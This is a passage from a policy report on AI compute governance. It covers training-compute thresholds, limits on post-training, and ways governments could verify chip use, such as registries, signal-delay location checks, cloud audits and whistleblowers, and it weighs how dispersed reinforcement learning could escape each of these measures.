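Cursor's Composer 2.5 may fall between the European and American thresholds. On the rough estimates given earlier, Moonshot's base model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's additional training took over 3 × 10^25. If those figures are right, the total is well above the EU threshold and less than half the American one. Cursor would also pass the one-third test on either definition, since even a fifth of its additional training would have used about as much compute as the whole base model.

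### A separate limit on post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring required for those above 10^22. It would separately prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to try to deal with base models already in circulation when the ban began. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks.

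The separate, lower limit exists because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but governments can still stop large modifications to it. Scher and colleagues list two open-weight models that already exceed the main limit: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24. If the main limit applied only to new computation, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP of RL to either model without breaking the rule. The lower limit reduces that amount by a factor of ten.

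DeepSeek-R1's RL took an estimated 2.5 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which would have been just within the limit. Xiaomi's RL run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would probably have exceeded it, since its $2.6 million budget pays for between 1.6 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. The RL in the worked example would be 30 times over the limit.

The agreement would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to keep them in a monitored facility, since a limit this low could not be enforced by looking for large data centres. At 10 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^23 operations, so limiting the size of unmonitored clusters helps enforce the limit on post-training. A developer that spread its rollouts over many small clusters could go faster, which is one reason the plan also involves tracking chips.

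Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement mainly restricts training, and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. They worry that a discovery allowing much better use of inference or fine-tuning could come with little warning. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much in two years as 9 × 10^23 does now. Partly for these reasons, they argue for restricting research on AI methods as well as computation, which would be far more intrusive than any existing law.

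### Improvements made outside the model

Even a perfect count of training compute leaves out what people do with a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that this omission is becoming a serious weakness in rules attached to models (*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, 2026). By "non-model gains" they mean improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training, so gains from ordinary RL are excluded.

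They describe three sources of such gains. Inference gains come from test-time compute. Systems gains come from giving a model tools, using software to coordinate several agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data. In one of their examples of inference gains, an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini by combining its attempts in a new way.

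Their main example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, which Google built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first system based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Once people know how to build such a system, the method can spread freely, and building one costs little compared with pretraining. Tests done before a model's release may understate what it can do, because the developer can't anticipate every system that others will build around it.

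A better base model still makes all these methods work better. Goemans and colleagues accept that Big Sleep and many other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best results still require the best model. They want rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers in addition to rules for models.

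Ruiloba Portilla defends compute thresholds with the data on test-time compute described earlier, in which models trained with more compute did better at every token budget. The analysis also compared models released in successive half-years. In every period, scores eventually flattened, and the gain from each additional token did not change consistently over time. But newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute is still a workable basis for regulation if governments allow for the extra capability that inference can add.

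Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different purposes. Training compute is a reasonable way to identify the most capable models of a given year, because their developers can also use more inference. It is a poor way to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, because each year's new models trained just under the threshold are more capable than the last. A government with this second aim would have to keep lowering its threshold, and its law would cover more and more developers.

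Ord's report for GovAI suggests two ways regulation could adapt. A law could add a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. This would make the rules more complicated and blur a fairly clear line. Regulators could also rely more on testing what models can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU could move to capability tests under its existing law, while California would have to change its statute. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks.

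### Who does the counting

All four laws rely on developers to calculate their own totals. In the EU, a developer must estimate its total before the large pretraining run starts and keep track of it afterwards. If it notifies the Commission, it must report the total in FLOP to two significant figures and explain its method. It can use any method it judges accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. In the worked example, a developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report an honest estimate of 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

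Even that margin is hard to meet by counting chips and hours, because utilisation in RL is so uncertain. A developer can instead count the tokens its models generated, but an outsider doesn't have those records.

The American laws require even less information about compute. California's transparency reports must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the FLOP used to train it. New York requires large developers to file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the responsible office can ask for more. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and auditors will have access to unpublished documents. But the audits apply only to companies that already count as large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly decided its model was below 10^26 FLOP wouldn't have to hire an auditor who might catch the mistake.

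California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. Verification would be hard for a compute total that includes RL and synthetic data. In the worked example, whether the model is above the EU threshold depends on 4 × 10^24 FLOP of data generation, and only the developer's records would show whether a model had later trained on the generated text.

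## What can be monitored besides large sites?

Besides looking for large sites, a government that doesn't want to rely on a developer's own figures can track who owns advanced chips and roughly where they are, examine the work done inside data centres, and listen to the people who work there. These measures are useful here only if they still work when training looks like inference and when the chips are spread over many places.

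*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. A verifier has to confirm that the chips did the work their operator declared and that this work followed the rules. It also has to confirm that the operator did no undeclared work, either in known data centres or on hidden chips. The report describes six largely independent "layers". One uses security features built into AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

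### Counting chips

A chip registry would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report sales, moves and disposals. The registry wouldn't depend on the workload or on how many buildings the chips are in. An H100 would count as one chip whether it is updating weights, generating rollouts or sitting idle.

Dispersal even makes a registry more useful, because the same work takes more chips and a developer trying to hide it would have to keep more of them out of the records. In the earlier 10^26 FLOP example, pretraining would take 33,000 H100s, which would cost about $1 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use. RL would take 116,000, which would cost about $3.5 billion.

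A verifier could test the registry by sampling. Baker and colleagues propose checking random chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. If 1 percent of an owner's chips are missing, a random sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The same sample size works however many chips the owner has.

Verifiers could inspect some chips without travelling to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips), so sending chips for inspection would add little disruption. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet.

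Governments don't have a comprehensive registry either. American export filings show how many chips a company has shipped, but not how many are at a site today. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres with a special authorisation. Chips also pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers, and become harder to track with each sale.

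A new registry would start with a large gap because companies have already bought millions of chips, though Baker and colleagues think officials could retroactively confirm where many of them are. Smuggling is another gap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a 2025 Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, as many as the pretraining run in the example needs. An American registry would also miss chips that China makes for itself.

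### Who is renting the chips?

A registry would list the cloud company for a rented chip, not the customer using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and the chip's location would be the same either way.

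American export rules did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. That changed on November 19, when a new rule began requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the rule depends on the customer's identity as well as the chip's location, officials need to know who is really behind each account to apply it.

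Much of the information needed for monitoring already exists. Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware measures by readiness. It lists cloud companies' billing and usage records as "currently deployable" because the companies already collect them, and checks on customers' identities and owners as "near-term", the next level. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud companies report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, and rate these audits as novel and moderately effective.

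Such an audit would count rollouts and synthetic data along with ordinary training, so it wouldn't matter that they look like inference. But it would be better to report chip-hours as well as FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default figure when a cloud company can't measure a customer's utilisation, and a default chosen for pretraining could be far too high for RL. Cloud companies would also need to share records to catch compute structuring, and the audits wouldn't cover a developer that uses its own chips.

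### Locating chips by signal delay

Someone can move a chip after registering it, so several proposals would have the chip help prove where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves its identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

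maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply over a fibre connection arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A slower reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine measurements from several landmarks. Each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip has to be in the area where the circles overlap.

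Measuring signal delay can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That is often enough to show which country the chip is in, but not which building. The method is therefore much better suited to catching smuggled chips than to finding a small rollout site, and it couldn't tell twenty small sites in one city from one large one. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals are unreliable inside data centres and easy to fake.

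The method is more useful with a registry, because officials could then compare a chip's measured position with its declared address and investigate chips that stop replying or whose delay suddenly changes. It works whatever the chip is computing, but only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so chips that disappear on the way to a data centre would never reply.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares signal-delay location checks with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It concludes that signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the most robust and feasible approach. But it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. According to the report, the checks are likely to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs.

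The equipment is fairly cheap. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia's chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so the company would only need to update the chips' built-in software. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

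Estimates differ on how long the checks would take to introduce. Avellar and Grunewald include them among measures the United States could put in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible but estimates that they would take two to four years to introduce. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of that law, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

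In March a House committee passed a version of the proposed Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be signal-delay checks, on-site audits or something else. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes this version. Rehman objects that it asks for "periodic" rather than random audits, which might give owners time to prepare. Congress is considering the bill for its annual defence legislation. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that in early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip restrictions for the same legislation. The act would cover only exported chips, so it wouldn't help officials track the chips that American laboratories use at home.

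### Registering clusters by memory

Rules on registering clusters have usually defined a large cluster by its arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, for example, covers any cluster faster than 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, whatever its speed.

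A rollout site needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Otherwise, it must use a smaller model or split the model with another site, which is slow over a long connection. Chips with similar arithmetic speeds can have very different amounts of memory, so speed alone is a poor guide to the size of model a cluster can run.

A memory threshold is well suited to RL because rollout workers are usually limited by memory rather than arithmetic. A site just below the threshold could hold Cursor's Composer 2, but would have only about 180 gigabytes left for answers in progress. It would have to generate answers in small batches, which wastes much of the chips' speed. The threshold would hinder smaller models less. It would restrict training more than rollouts, because a trainer needs far more memory than a rollout worker for the same weights.

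The rule would exempt most small users, since an ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit. The rule wouldn't need new technology, but no government has adopted one like it, and officials would still have to find owners who failed to register. Kryś and colleagues suggest a related change, giving more weight in export controls to how fast a chip reads its memory. That speed constrains text generation, so such a control would affect rollouts more directly than a limit on arithmetic.

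### Checking declared work

If an operator lets verifiers into a data centre, they can check the operator's records against what the chips did. In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares its models, data and code and saves some intermediate results. The verifier picks random segments of the work, reruns them and checks that the results roughly match.

For an RL run, the verifier could load the version of the weights that is said to have generated an answer and test whether it would have produced that text. The verifier could also repeat a weight update using the saved answers and scores. INTELLECT-2 used a version of the first test to check its volunteers' answers, and the check's speed is an encouraging sign that verifiers could do this without too much compute. However, INTELLECT-2's developer wrote the software and chose the tasks, whereas a government would be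 checking the developer.

Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a small cluster that both sides guard, so the operator would not have to hand over its weights. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, and the operator would control what information left the building, which might be as little as "pass" or "fail".

Re-running can show that a model wrote a piece of text, but not what the text was for. An operator could truthfully declare that a model had written a billion answers without disclosing that the answers were later used to train another model. To find such undeclared training, Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' activity. Fine-tuning on a small set of synthetic data might still go unnoticed, since even the best power records have a margin of error of several percent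 of a chip's capacity.

Network taps, which record a sample of the data moving between chips, could be especially helpful for RL because they could reveal new weights being sent frequently to rollout workers. But taps can read the traffic only if it is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

Alternatively, the chips could keep the records themselves. A meter on each chip could count all its operations, including those for rollouts. The chip could also sign certificates stating which model and data it had used, which would help link the operations to a particular model. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of the underlying security features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation.

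These features are not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined state. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections, and manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't need to withstand every attack, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it.

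Dispersal makes all these checks more expensive, because a verifier needs access or equipment at each site. The checks also work only at sites the verifier knows about.

### Why limits on links may miss rollouts

Some proposals would prevent chips from exchanging data quickly outside a small approved group. This is a sensible way to restrict ordinary pretraining, which uses fast connections between servers. For example, each server in the Solar Open cluster had links totalling 3,200 gigabits a second for pretraining.

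An entire site generating rollouts for Composer 2 needs only about 2.6 gigabits a second, by the earlier estimate. A bandwidth limit a thousand times below a training server's normal network speed could therefore stop ordinary pretraining without stopping rollouts.

The limit would still restrict the RL trainer, but it would barely affect the other four fifths or so of the work in runs like INTELLECT-2 and Beam. A government could restrict rollouts too by making the approved groups too small to hold a large model, but that would also prevent companies from serving large models to customers.

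### People, visits and payments

A registry can show that a company has 100,000 chips, but the company's researchers know what the chips are for. That makes whistleblowers especially valuable when training looks like inference. Developing a large model also involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the 2023 GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in the 2024 Gemini paper.

One proposal is to let employees see confidentially what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements, and to have them meet verifiers regularly in person. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage people to come forward. Governments could start such programmes quickly because they already use similar ones in other fields. Interviews could reveal inconsistencies even if no employee intended to report anything.

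Spreading chips across more sites increases the number of people who might talk, since each site needs staff to install and maintain it. If the RL example used only unregistered clusters of 16 H100s, it would need more than 7,000 of them. But a technician at one of these sites might think the machines were serving customers, so the extra staff would be more likely to know that the chips exist than what they are used for. A state can also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues warn that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

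Inspectors can follow up on whistleblowers' reports. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective, although costly. They also describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working copies of servers already smuggled to China. Inspectors therefore need to read machines' labels and also test that the machines work. At a rollout site, they would also need the logs to distinguish rollouts from customers' requests.

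Inspections are less useful for finding sites. Baker and colleagues say that decentralised training makes hidden clusters harder to find through satellite images and inspections, but that whistleblowers and checks on chip ownership could still work if a developer used many small clusters. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology, so it has to choose its visits carefully.

Financial records can help a monitor choose what to inspect. It is hard to spend $3.5 billion on chips without involving banks, suppliers and auditors, and dividing the chips among many sites adds leases and electricity bills. Authorities already know how to investigate such records. But a project as small as Xiaomi's $2.6 million RL run would be unlikely to stand out in them.

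### Comparing the measures

Rahman concludes that developers could carry out large training runs on dispersed hardware, though at a higher cost than in one cluster. Rahman also rates possible countermeasures against private groups and against states, and a chip registry with location checks gets the best overall rating. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would place an extreme burden on everyone else, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. The ratings are judgements based on an analysis of pretraining, so the table adds how well each measure would work for RL.

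| Measure | When training looks like inference | When chips are dispersed | Readiness | Rahman's rating: private groups / states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Unaffected | More useful, since there are more chips to account for | Partial records exist; no comprehensive registry | High / medium, with location checks |
| Signal-delay checks | Unaffected | Can show the country, seldom the site | Working prototype; one to four years | Included above |
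| Registration by memory | Well suited to large models | Misses sites below the threshold | Needs a new rule but no new technology | Medium / medium |
| Cloud records | Count the computing, but not its purpose | Require companies to share records | Data available; audits untested | Not rated |
| Re-running declared work | Can confirm who wrote a text, not its later use | Only at known sites | Needs research and trusted clusters | Not rated |
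| On-chip metering | Counts all operations | Only on chips that have it | At least several years | Not rated |
| Limits on links | Restrict the trainer, but few rollouts | Weak against rollouts | Not built into current chips | Not rated |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal the purpose | More potential witnesses | Could start soon | High / low |
| Short-notice inspections | Need logs as well as a visit | Need leads | Established in arms control | Medium / medium |
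| Financial records | Unaffected | Useful for large purchases | Established | Not rated |

Most of the measures that work best for RL do not examine the workload, so they cannot show what registered chips are being used for. A laboratory with a million registered chips could use 100,000 of them for the RL run in the example, and every chip would still be accounted for and in the right place. To find out about that run, a government would need whistleblowers or access to the laboratory's records.

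### Is it realistic to govern computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that controlling AI in this way is unrealistic because it would mean governing general-purpose computing. Computers are everywhere and have countless uses unrelated to dangerous AI. If inference and training use the same machines, and small clusters can contribute to a large run, it seems hard to know where oversight should stop.

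The best answer is that most of these proposals cover a small part of computing. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to organisations that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, so phones, home computers and most companies' servers would be exempt. Only a few companies design and make these chips, so officials could start counting them at the factory. Spreading 116,000 chips over a hundred buildings wouldn't exempt a developer, because the proposal counts an organisation's chips together even if they are in many locations.

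Mueller's objection is stronger against attempts to control small runs. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would affect many more universities and businesses, and as chips improve, the same amount of computing will fit into cheaper and more common machines. Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably can't permanently prevent a fixed level of AI capability from spreading. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, giving governments time to prepare defences before others could match those systems.
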